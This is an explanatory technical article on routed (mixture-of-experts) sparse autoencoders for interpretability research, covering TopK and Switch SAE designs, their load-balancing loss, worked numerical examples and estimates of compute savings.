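# Routed and mixture-of-experts sparse autoencoders: cheaper dictionary learning by scoring only some of the latents

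## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and why is its encoder expensive?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state of the larger model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in code. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Some dictionaries have millions of entries, and a standard SAE compares every internal state with every entry, which takes a lot of computation. Routed, or mixture-of-experts, SAEs aim to reduce this computation by dividing the dictionary into smaller parts and searching only some of them for each state.

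A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many SAE experiments, an activation in the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) has 768 numbers. Each of these numbers on its own seldom has a clear meaning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) uses the superposition hypothesis to explain why. The hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. If that is right, a dictionary that recovers the features needs many more entries than the activation has numbers.

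### The TopK autoencoder

Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Each latent has a row in the encoder, which computes its activation, and a column in the decoder, which is scaled by that activation and added to the reconstruction. The number of latents is the width, $M$. Researchers choose the width before training, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes it from the unknown number of features in the model.

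The usual baseline is the TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, built at OpenAI on an older idea by Makhzani and Frey. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $d$ numbers, it computes

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}.$$

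The encoder subtracts a learned bias $\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$, which acts as a centre for the data, then multiplies the result by the $M \times d$ matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ to get one score, or pre-activation, for each latent. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its latent's decoder column, adds up the results and adds the bias back. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

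Earlier SAEs reduced the number of active latents with a penalty on the size of the latent values instead of a hard limit. The penalty also shrank the useful values towards zero, and researchers had to tune it until roughly the desired number of latents stayed active. With TopK, they set that number directly as $k$.

A toy case with three dimensions, five latents and $k = 2$ shows the whole procedure. Let the activation be (4.4, 3.7, 3) and the bias (1, 0, 1), so that the encoder works on the difference, (3.4, 3.7, 2). Let each latent's encoder row equal its decoder column. (In a trained SAE the two usually differ.)

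| Latent | Direction | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.0 | yes |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | yes |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.5 | no |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.44 | no |
| 5 | (0, −1, 0) | −3.7 | no |

The decoder adds 5 times the first direction to 2 times the second, which gives (3, 4, 2), then adds back the bias to get (4, 4, 3). The reconstruction differs from the activation by (0.4, −0.3, 0), a squared error of 0.25. With $k = 3$, latent 3 would also be kept, which in this example would make the reconstruction exact. With $k = 1$, the squared error would rise to 4.25. Scoring took 15 multiplications, three for each of the five latents, while decoding took six, and this imbalance is much larger at realistic sizes.

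### How researchers measure a reconstruction

L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents active per activation. For a TopK SAE, it is $k$. Reconstruction error, or MSE, is the squared distance between the reconstruction and the original activation, averaged over many activations. It depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error from always guessing the average activation. One minus that ratio is the fraction of variance explained. If the average activation in the toy case were (1, 0, 1), guessing it would give a squared error of 29.25, and the SAE would explain 1 − 0.25/29.25, or about 99.1%, of the variation in that single activation.

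An SAE can rebuild most of an activation and still lose the part that the language model uses. To test for this, researchers put the reconstruction in place of the original activation, let the model finish its computation and record its prediction loss. Loss recovered compares the result with two reference points:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

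$L_{\text{original}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace it. A score of 1 means that using the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means that the loss is as high as with zeros.

An SAE can score well on one of these two measures and worse on the other. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs with 24,576 latents and $k = 64$ at several places in GPT-2. On the residual stream at layer 8, the SAE explained 98.9% of the variance and recovered 99.4% of the loss. On the output of layer 2's MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer, it explained 99.9% of the variance but recovered only 88.8% of the loss. On the attention output of the same layer, it explained only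 91.9% of the variance but recovered 99.7% of the loss.

Loss recovered also makes weak reconstructions look good when the activation comes from the residual stream. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model's predictions so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure. Yet with the SAE's reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A gap of half a percentage point in loss recovered between two SAEs may therefore matter more than it seems.

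Gao and colleagues call it unfair to compare MSE between SAEs of different widths, because a wider dictionary has more directions to choose from and so reaches a lower error more easily. They note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, by having a latent for every possible direction, yet would reveal no structure. Error therefore measures how accurately a dictionary reconstructs activations at a given sparsity, but not whether its latents are meaningful.

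### The one step that stays dense

A training step has six main computations, and in a naive implementation each one runs over the full width of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines, called sparse kernels, that skip the zeros that TopK produces.

| Computation | What it produces | What the zeros make unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | A score for every latent | Nothing |
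| Decoder forward pass | The reconstruction | Columns of inactive latents |
| Decoder gradient | Changes to the decoder columns | Changes for inactive latents |
| Latent gradient | The effect of each latent's value on the error | Values for inactive latents |
| Encoder gradient | Changes to the encoder rows | Changes for inactive latents |
| Pre-bias gradient | A change to the shared bias | Most of the work, because a sum over the batch comes before the multiplication by the encoder weights |

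A kernel can't speed up the encoder forward pass in the same way, because that pass runs before the active latents are known. The other five computations run after TopK has selected them. TopK can't pick the 32 largest of 24,576 scores until the encoder has computed all of them, so a kernel has no zeros to skip.

Gao and colleagues estimated a theoretical gain of up to six times when all the other work takes almost no compute, because only one of six dense computations remains. In practice, they found that the encoder pass made up much of the remaining compute.

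For an SAE on GPT-2 small with $d = 768$ and $M = 24{,}576$, scoring the latents takes 768 × 24,576, or about 18.9 million, multiplications per token. If $k$ is 32, the SAE then discards 99.87% of the scores. Decoding the 32 remaining latents takes 32 × 768, or 24,576, multiplications, so the encoder does 768 times as many as the decoder. In 2025 the encoder still took more compute than the decoder, and Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) observe in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* that most earlier optimisation had gone into the decoder.

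Scoring every latent also takes a lot of memory, because training processes many activations at once and a plain implementation stores all their scores while it selects the largest. Mudide and colleagues used batches of 8,192 activations. At a width of 24,576, each batch produces about 201 million scores, more than ten times the number of weights in the encoder. If $k$ is 32, only 262,144 of those scores are kept. Gao and colleagues also report that the pre-activations took up much of the memory, and they had to split the work for their largest SAE 512 ways.

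The memory limit is easier to relax than the compute limit, because an implementation can compute the scores in blocks and recompute them later instead of storing them. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, an undated page by chanind-goodfire from the company Goodfire, reports measurements of this on a single H100 GPU. At 524,288 latents, recomputation cut peak memory from 44.6 to 22.9 GiB and made each step 39% slower. Together with 8-bit storage of the optimizer's running averages, it let a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents train on one GPU. That run lasted 200 steps, and the quality measurements stopped at 524,288 latents, so it shows only that training at the larger width fits in memory. The encoder must still score every latent, which takes about 2.4 billion multiplications per token for a million latents and activations of 2,304 numbers.

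### Why researchers wanted millions of latents

The encoder's compute matters mainly because 24,576 latents are not enough, and most of the evidence for this comes from 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of Anthropic's. The larger SAEs divided concepts more finely, with one San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE corresponding to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. They also covered rarer concepts. But even in the largest SAE, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, all of which the model could list when asked.

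They then looked for a rule relating a concept's frequency to whether it has its own latent, using 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept became more likely than not to have its own latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of living latents (those that still activate at all). By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with on the order of a billion living latents. For activations the size of GPT-2 small's, the encoder would then perform 768 billion multiplications per token.

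This 2024 estimate is extrapolated from three SAEs on one model. It gives the size of a dictionary with a dedicated latent for each rare concept, which may be larger than a given use of the SAE requires. Templeton and colleagues point out that an SAE can also represent a concept by combining broader latents. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

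A wider dictionary also needs more training tokens, in addition to more compute per token. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as the width to the power 0.65 on GPT-4. If that trend held and compute per token grew in proportion to width, a dictionary ten times as wide would take about 45 times as much compute to train. They expected the token requirement to grow faster eventually, because otherwise each latent would have almost no examples to learn from. If it grew in proportion to width, as Templeton and colleagues assume in a rough estimate, training would take 100 times as much compute.

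The encoder also wastes compute on dead latents, those that never activate, because scoring one takes as much compute as scoring a live latent. About 65% of the latents in the 34-million-latent SAE were dead over a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million alive. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7% at 16 million latents by starting each encoder row parallel to its decoder column and adding a training loss that gives dead latents something to reconstruct.

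Open research in 2025 and 2026 has often used much smaller dictionaries. Kurochkin and colleagues worked with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) covers widths from 16,000 to 524,000 on Google's Gemma-2-2B. Researchers testing a new design have to train many SAEs, and they have enough compute to do that at these widths, so their choices do not show that the larger dictionaries were unnecessary.

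### Computing only part of a network

An encoder can use less computation by building many scores from fewer projections. Kurochkin and colleagues do this by combining pairs of intermediate values, and they report cutting encoder computation by more than 40% while losing less than 1% in explained variance. Their encoder still produces a candidate value for every latent.

Conditional computation goes further by running only part of the network on each input. Mudide and colleagues trace the idea to Jacobs and colleagues, who in 1991 proposed training several networks, each handling its own portion of the possible inputs. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues turned this into a general-purpose component, the sparsely-gated mixture-of-experts layer, which has a set of expert networks and a small router network that picks which experts to run on each input. A model can then store far more weights than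 it uses on any one input, and Shazeer and colleagues reached 137 billion parameters this way. In 2022 Fedus and colleagues simplified the layer so that the router picks a single expert. This Switch layer takes less computation to run and trains more stably, and they used it to build language models with more than a trillion parameters.

A TopK SAE seems a natural candidate for the same treatment, since it scores all of its latents on every token and then sets nearly all of them to zero. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues called combining mixture-of-experts layers with autoencoders a promising direction, and expected it to make much larger dictionaries practical. Later that year, Mudide and colleagues combined the two in the Switch SAE, which puts a router in front of many small TopK SAEs.

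## How does a Switch sparse autoencoder route an activation?

The router of a Switch SAE consists mainly of one small matrix. It picks one of $N$ experts for each activation, and only that expert runs. Mudide and colleagues described the design on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 and published their paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

### From activation to reconstruction

The router subtracts its own learned bias, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{router}}$, from the activation $\mathbf{x}$ and multiplies the result by an $N \times d$ matrix. This gives one number, called a logit, for each expert. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to 1:

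$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{router}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{router}}), \qquad p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j}}.$$

The router selects the most probable expert, $i^* = \arg\max_i p_i(\mathbf{x})$. Each expert is a TopK SAE with $M/N$ latents and no bias of its own, so for an input $\mathbf{v}$ it computes

$$E_i(\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_i \, \text{TopK}(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_i \mathbf{v}).$$

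The input to the selected expert is the activation minus a second bias, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$, which all the experts share. The Switch SAE multiplies the expert's output by the router probability and adds the shared bias back:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = p_{i^*}(\mathbf{x}) \, E_{i^*}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}.$$

The latents of the other experts all count as zero, so L0 is $k$, just as in a dense TopK SAE.

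Each row of the router matrix is a direction that the router compares with the activation, so the router resembles the encoder of a tiny SAE with $N$ latents. Mudide and colleagues note this resemblance but leave open how the router's directions relate to the features inside each expert. With 16 experts on GPT-2 small, the router adds only 13,056 weights, including its bias, compared with about 37.7 million in the encoders and decoders of a dictionary with 24,576 latents.

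The router chooses the expert with the largest logit, since softmax keeps the logits in the same order. Multiplying $\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{router}}$ by a positive number multiplies every logit by that number, so the same logit stays largest. The choice of expert therefore depends only on the direction of $\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{router}}$, and its length affects only how high the winning probability is.

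### A toy case with three experts

For example, a Switch SAE with three experts, three latents per expert and $k = 2$ might receive the activation from the earlier toy case, (4.4, 3.7, 3). If the router's bias is (0.4, 0.7, 1), the router subtracts it and uses the result, (4, 3, 2).

| Expert | Router row | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.3) | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 | 0.13 |
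| 3 | (−0.2, 0.1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.07 |

The router picks expert 1. The shared bias is still (1, 0, 1), and subtracting it from the activation gives the expert's input, (3.4, 3.7, 2). In this example, the expert's three latents are latents 1 to 3 of the earlier dictionary. TopK again keeps the first two, with scores of 5.0 and 2.0, and the expert's output is (3, 4, 2).

The Switch SAE then multiplies the output by 0.80, which gives (2.4, 3.2, 1.6), and adds the bias to get (3.4, 3.2, 2.6). The squared error is 1.41, compared with 0.25 for the dense SAE, because the multiplication makes the output too small. Training can correct this, as the next part shows.

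The Switch SAE never scores the other six latents. Suppose expert 2 contains a latent with the direction (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). Its score would be 5.4, and at full size it alone would reconstruct the activation with a squared error of only 0.09. The router can miss this latent because it selects an expert before the SAE scores any latents, using three separate directions that may not align with the latents' directions.

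### Why multiply by the probability?

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which measures how the loss changes when the weight changes slightly. Picking the largest logit gives no useful gradient. If the first logit in the toy case rises from 2.0 to 2.01, the router still picks expert 1, so without the multiplication the reconstruction would stay the same and its error could never train the router. Multiplying by the probability makes training possible because a small change in the logit changes the probability, which changes the reconstruction and its error.

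If $\mathbf{e}$ is the output of the selected expert and $p$ its probability, the derivative of the squared error is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 = -2\, \mathbf{e} \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}).$$

In the toy case, $\mathbf{e}$ is (3, 4, 2) and the remaining error is (1.0, 0.5, 0.4), so the derivative is −11.6. Raising $p$ would reduce the error, so a training step raises the first logit and lowers the other two. If the output were too large instead, the sign would flip and the step would lower the first logit and raise the other two.

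This signal indicates whether to scale the selected expert's output up or down, but not how well another expert would have done. In the toy case, it raises the router's probability for expert 1 even though expert 2 has a latent that fits better. For this reason, Shazeer and colleagues, who introduced the sparsely-gated layer in 2017, suspected that a router could learn only by running at least two experts and comparing them.

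Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, tested whether a router can learn with only one active expert, using language models with 128 experts per layer. After 100,000 training steps, models with one active expert and models with two were within about 0.01 of each other in log perplexity, a measure of prediction loss, in all three settings compared. The one-expert models also reached a fixed quality threshold sooner in two of the three. So a router can learn from a single active expert, at least in a language model. Mudide and colleagues adopted the one-expert rule and left the use of several active experts to future work.

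#### The effect on the size of the latents

The multiplication also changes the scale of the latents. At a probability of 0.80, an expert's output has to be 1/0.80, or 1.25, times as large before the multiplication to be the right size after it. Mudide and colleagues fix the length of every decoder column at 1, so the extra size has to come from the latent values. If the encoder rows in the toy case grow by a quarter, the two active latents become 6.25 and 2.5, the final output is (3, 4, 2) again, the squared error falls back to 0.25, and the derivative with respect to $p$ becomes zero.

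An encoder row has only one length, however, while the probability varies from one activation to the next. If an expert's rows suit a probability of 0.80 and the router sends it an activation with a probability of 0.50, the output will be 62.5% of the right size. Even if the expert has the right latents in the right proportions, the reconstruction will miss about 14% of the activation's squared distance from the shared bias. The shrinkage could be much stronger early in training. If a router starts out giving 128 experts nearly equal probabilities, the highest is only slightly above 1/128.

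In a Switch SAE, a latent's contribution to the reconstruction is its value multiplied by the router probability. A value of 5 contributes 4 at a probability of 0.80 and 2.5 at a probability of 0.50. A researcher who compares a feature's strength across tokens therefore needs to use these products instead of the raw latent values.

The router can receive a gradient without this change of scale. *Switch Transformer*, labml's annotated implementation of the language-model layer, has an option to multiply the output by $p$ divided by a copy of $p$ that the training software treats as a constant. The ratio is always 1, so the output keeps its size, but a gradient still reaches the router. *MoETTA* (2025), a method for adapting an image classifier to corrupted pictures while it is in use, does the same with a router over small normalisation experts.

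*MoETTA* also gives a rough idea of how much this gradient matters. Blocking the gradient from the main loss to the router lowered average accuracy from 66.2% to 64.0%. The router was still useful, perhaps because the load-balancing loss continued to train it. However, an image classifier is very different from an SAE, and Mudide and colleagues' experiments all use the plain multiplication.

### Keeping all the experts in use

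A router trained only to reduce reconstruction error can end up sending most activations to a few experts. An expert that receives more activations gets more training, which improves its reconstructions and can lead the router to send it even more. The latents in the neglected experts then take up memory but learn very little.

Mudide and colleagues counter this with a load-balancing loss, which they take from Fedus and colleagues. For a batch of $T$ activations it uses two quantities for each expert:

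$$f_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\mathbf{x}} \mathbb{1}\{i^*(\mathbf{x}) = i\}, \qquad P_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\mathbf{x}} p_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

The first, $f_i$, is the fraction of the batch that the router sends to expert $i$. The second, $P_i$, is the average probability that the router gives to expert $i$ over the whole batch, including activations that go elsewhere. The load-balancing loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i.$$

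The factor $N$ makes the loss equal 1 under uniform routing, whatever the number of experts.

For example, a router with two experts might send three of a batch of four activations to expert 1, giving that expert a probability of 0.7 for each of those three and 0.3 for the fourth. Then $f$ is (0.75, 0.25), $P$ is (0.6, 0.4), and the loss is 2 × (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 1.10, compared with 1.00 for uniform routing.

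Only $P$ has a gradient, because $f$ depends on which expert has the largest probability for each activation. As *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains, $f$ acts as a fixed weight at each training step. In this batch, the weight on expert 1's average probability is three times the weight on expert 2's, so the loss moves probability from expert 1 to expert 2 for all four activations. Eventually some activations move to expert 2, which changes $f$.

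The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\mathbf{x}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \alpha \, d \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The reconstruction term sums squared errors over $d$ numbers, so it grows with $d$. Multiplying the balancing term by $d$ as well gives the same $\alpha$ roughly the same effect on models of different sizes. Mudide and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a tunable setting. On GPT-2 small, an $\alpha$ of 1 would give the balancing loss a weight of 768, so the weighted term would be about 77 higher for the uneven batch above than for a uniform one. Fedus and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 after trying values from 0.1 down to 0.00001, but their main loss was a language model's prediction error, so that value does not carry over directly to an SAE.

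Fedus and colleagues wanted tokens spread evenly across experts because each expert could take only a fixed number per batch, and any token sent to a full expert skipped the layer. Mudide and colleagues also use the balancing loss to reduce overhead from uneven loads, and they report that it improves reconstruction as well.

In the *MoETTA* experiments, removing the load-balancing loss reduced average accuracy from 66.2% to 21.3%. But accuracy was highest when the loss had a small weight, and the researchers suggest that too much emphasis on balance stops the router from assigning experts according to the input. The same trade-off could affect a Switch SAE, because some kinds of activation are more common than others and an equal split may force the router to separate activations that belong together.

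### Uniform routing does not minimise the loss

It is not strictly true that uniform routing minimizes the balancing loss, although Fedus and colleagues, Mudide and colleagues after them, and *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* in 2026 all state that it does. A counterexample keeps three of the four activations on expert 1 but changes the probabilities as follows.

| Activation | Probability of expert 1 | Probability of expert 2 | Selected expert |
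|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 2 |
| Batch average | 0.40 | 0.60 | |

$f$ stays at (0.75, 0.25) but $P$ becomes (0.4, 0.6), so the loss is 2 × (0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 0.90. This uneven batch therefore has a lower loss than a uniform one. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) also notes in passing that balanced routing is not the global minimum.

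Rewriting the loss shows why this happens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = 1 + N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(f_i - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)\left(P_i - \tfrac{1}{N}\right).$$

The loss exceeds 1 when experts with more than an equal share of activations ($f$) also tend to have more than an equal share of probability ($P$). It falls below 1 when the experts that receive the most activations are chosen by narrow margins and have much lower probability than the chosen expert on the rest. If either $f$ or $P$ is uniform, no expert deviates from an equal share of it, so the loss is exactly 1 whatever the other is.

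With two experts, the loss can fall to about 0.875 when one expert receives three quarters of the batch by narrow margins in probability and has almost no probability on the rest. The loss can fall further with more experts. With 128, it can be about 0.75 even when one expert receives half the batch. This happens if the router gives all the experts nearly equal probabilities on that half and divides the other half evenly among the remaining 127, assigning a probability of almost 1 to the chosen expert each time.

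The appendix to *MoETTA* contains an attempted proof that the loss can't fall below 1. The winning probability for each activation is at least $1/N$, as the proof states, but the proof then wrongly treats the average winning probability as equal to $\sum_i f_i P_i$. The two differ because $P_i$ also counts the probabilities of activations that go to other experts. In the batch above, the average winning probability is 0.63, while the sum is 0.45.

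The error has limited consequences for training, because the gradient still lowers the busier expert's probability in the 0.90 batch. Expert 1 wins three of the activations so narrowly that a small change can flip them. If one flips, the routing becomes even and the loss returns to 1.00. If all three flip together, with expert 1's probability falling to 0.48 on each, expert 2 receives everything and the loss rises to 1.26. The low loss is therefore unlikely to last. But a loss of 1 or less doesn't prove that the experts share the work equally, so a researcher has to check $f$ itself.

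### The training recipe

Mudide and colleagues train the router and all the experts together, using the Adam optimiser. Much of their training method comes from earlier work on dense SAEs.

A Switch sparse autoencoder starts with each encoder row parallel to its decoder column, as in Gao and colleagues' work. Both biases start at the geometric median of a sample of activations, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Outliers affect this point less than they affect the mean. The two biases can take different values during training.

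Every decoder column is rescaled to length 1 at the start of training and after each step. The part of each column's gradient that points along the column is also removed, since it would only change the length, which the rescaling then restores. The learning rate follows the scaling law from Gao and colleagues and decreases linearly over the last 20% of training.

"Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders" takes no special measure against dead latents. It omits Gao and colleagues' extra loss, and it neither reinitialises dead latents nor gives them artificial gradients. It warns, however, that Switch SAEs on larger language models may need a version of the extra loss. The load-balancing loss can keep a whole expert from falling out of use, but it doesn't help a latent that never makes the top $k$ inside a frequently used expert.

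The main experiments use residual stream activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with text from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Training lasts 100,000 steps of 8,192 activations each, or about 819 million activations. Each expert holds only some of the latents and trains only on the activations routed to it. With eight experts and an even split, each expert trains on about 102 million activations, while a dense SAE trains all its latents on all 819 million.

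### Two ways to match a dense SAE

A Switch SAE with more than one expert can have the same number of latents as a dense SAE or use about the same computation per activation, but not both. Mudide and colleagues therefore compare the designs once with the same number of latents and once with about the same computation.

In a width-matched comparison, the Switch SAE and the dense SAE store the same number of latents, but the Switch SAE uses less computation because it scores only one expert's latents. In a FLOP-matched comparison, both SAEs perform about the same number of floating-point operations per activation. Each expert is then as wide as the entire dense SAE, so the Switch SAE stores about $N$ times as many latents. The dense SAE has 24,576 latents in both comparisons.

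| Comparison | Experts | Latents per expert | Total width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width-matched | 16 | 1,536 | 24,576 |
| Width-matched | 32 | 768 | 24,576 |
| Width-matched | 64 | 384 | 24,576 |
| Width-matched | 128 | 192 | 24,576 |
| FLOP-matched | 2 | 24,576 | 49,152 |
| FLOP-matched | 4 | 24,576 | 98,304 |
| FLOP-matched | 8 | 24,576 | 196,608 |

The width-matched comparison shows how much routing reduces reconstruction quality when the dictionary size stays the same. In its most extreme case, with 128 experts, each expert has only 192 latents, so TopK keeps a third of them when $k = 64$ and all of them when $k = 192$.

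The FLOP-matched comparison is closer to the choice a researcher faces with a fixed amount of compute, which could train either a dense dictionary or a larger routed one. The Switch SAE's wider dictionary gives it the usual advantage in reconstruction error, and the comparison doesn't count the storage needed for the additional weights. An eight-expert Switch SAE has about 302 million encoder and decoder weights, eight times as many as its dense baseline.

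## How much computation does routing save?

The standard estimate is that a Switch SAE with 24,576 latents and 128 experts takes about 96 times less computation per activation than a dense SAE of the same width. That number depends on which operations the estimate includes. It also covers only arithmetic, and a GPU can spend much of its time moving data.

### Counting the active weights

Mudide and colleagues estimate computation from the active weights, meaning those that an SAE uses on a given activation. A dense SAE has $Md$ weights in its encoder and $Md$ in its decoder, and their paper counts them all as active. A Switch SAE uses the whole router but only one expert's encoder and decoder. Leaving out the biases, the two counts are

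$$A_{\text{dense}} = 2Md, \qquad A_{\text{switch}} = dN + \frac{2Md}{N}.$$

Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOPs) per active weight for each activation. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about four. For a dense SAE this comes to $12Md$ FLOPs, or $2Md$ for each of the six computations in a naive training step.

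With $d = 768$ and $M = 24{,}576$, the formulas give these values:

| Design | Router weights | Other active weights | Training FLOPs per activation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | none | 37,748,736 | 226.5 million | 1 |
| 16 experts | 12,288 | 2,359,296 | 14.2 million | 15.9 times |
| 32 experts | 24,576 | 1,179,648 | 7.2 million | 31.3 times |
| 64 experts | 49,152 | 589,824 | 3.8 million | 59.1 times |
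| 128 experts | 98,304 | 294,912 | 2.4 million | 96.0 times |

With 16 or 32 experts, routing reduces computation by a factor just under the number of experts. With 128, the router holds a quarter of the active weights, so the forum post's figure of "up to 128x" leaves out a significant amount of computation at this dictionary size. Mudide and colleagues treat the router's computation as negligible and note that this approximation improves as the dictionary gets wider. With 128 experts and 1,048,576 latents, the reduction would be 127x.

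### How many experts are worth having?

Each additional expert makes the experts smaller but adds a row to the router. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, $dN = 2Md/N$, which happens at

$$N = \sqrt{2M}.$$

For 24,576 latents, the saving is largest at about 222 experts, where it is $\sqrt{M/2}$, or about 111 times. Both 192 and 256 experts divide the latents evenly and save about 110 times, so going from 128 experts to either number gains little. It would also leave TopK fewer latents to choose from. With 256 experts, each has only 96 latents, and $k = 64$ keeps two thirds of them.

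The activation size $d$ cancels out of the saving. Mudide and colleagues expect greater acceleration on larger language models. By this count, that would come from the wider dictionaries such models need, because the best possible saving grows with the square root of the dictionary's width. For a dictionary with a billion latents, the best split would be about 44,700 experts of 22,400 latents each, which would reduce computation by a factor of about 22,400.

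At that size, the router alone would compare each activation with 44,700 directions. Mudide and colleagues suggest hierarchical routers as a way to use more experts. For example, if 256 experts were sorted into 16 groups of 16, a router could choose a group and then an expert within it, making 32 comparisons instead of 256. But if it chose the wrong group, it would never compare the activation with the best expert.

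### A dense baseline with a sparse decoder

The $2Md$ count makes the dense SAE look more expensive than it has to be. With Gao and colleagues' sparse kernels, a dense SAE decodes only $k$ latents. The forum post counts the forward pass this way. Without the biases, the number of active weights is

$$d(M + k) \quad \text{for a dense SAE and} \quad d\left(N + \frac{M}{N} + k\right) \quad \text{for a Switch SAE.}$$

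With $k = 32$, the savings become about 15.5 times with 16 experts, 29.6 with 32, 51.3 with 64 and 69.9 with 128. At 128 experts, the router accounts for 36% of the remaining computation, the expert's encoder for 55% and the decoder for 9%. The best number of experts also falls, to about $\sqrt{M}$, or 157.

In a full training step with sparse kernels, the decoder's forward pass and the gradients for the decoder, latents and encoder each take about $kd$ multiplications in both designs. The Switch SAE needs another $dN$ for the router's gradient. The totals are then $d(M + 4k)$ for the dense SAE and $d(2N + M/N + 4k)$ for the Switch SAE. With 128 experts and $k = 32$, the dense SAE needs about 43 times as many multiplications as the Switch SAE. Routing still removes most of the arithmetic, but the saving is less than half the 96-fold estimate because sparse kernels already reduce the dense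 SAE's computation.

None of these counts includes the computation needed to run the language model that produces the activations. Getting an activation from layer 8 of GPT-2 small requires running about eight of the model's twelve layers, which takes roughly 113 million FLOPs per token. Adding this to the paper's estimates gives about 340 million FLOPs for the dense SAE and 116 million for the Switch SAE with 128 experts, which reduces computation by a factor of about three. If both SAEs used sparse kernels, the overall reduction would be only a factor of about 1.3.

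Researchers can spread the computation of running the language model over several SAEs by storing its activations and training each SAE on them. This computation also matters less for wide dictionaries. By the $12Md$ formula, a dense SAE with 1,048,576 latents on the same activations would take about 9.7 billion FLOPs per token, and running the language model would add only about 1%.

### Less training compute for the same error

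A Switch SAE uses less computation per activation than a dense SAE of the same width, but its reconstruction error is higher. Matching the dense SAE's error therefore takes extra latents, which use up some of the saving. The paper on Switch SAEs compares the two types across a range of sizes, plotting reconstruction error against estimated training compute. Switch SAEs often reach the same error as dense SAEs with about a tenth of the compute.

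In the forum post, Mudide and colleagues trained a dense TopK SAE for 100,000 steps and compared it with FLOP-matched Switch SAEs with two, four and eight experts. All three Switch SAEs reached the dense SAE's final error in fewer than 20,000 steps. At 8,192 activations per step, that is fewer than 164 million activations instead of 819 million. Because the designs use about the same computation per activation, training compute also falls at least fivefold, from about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ to 3.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

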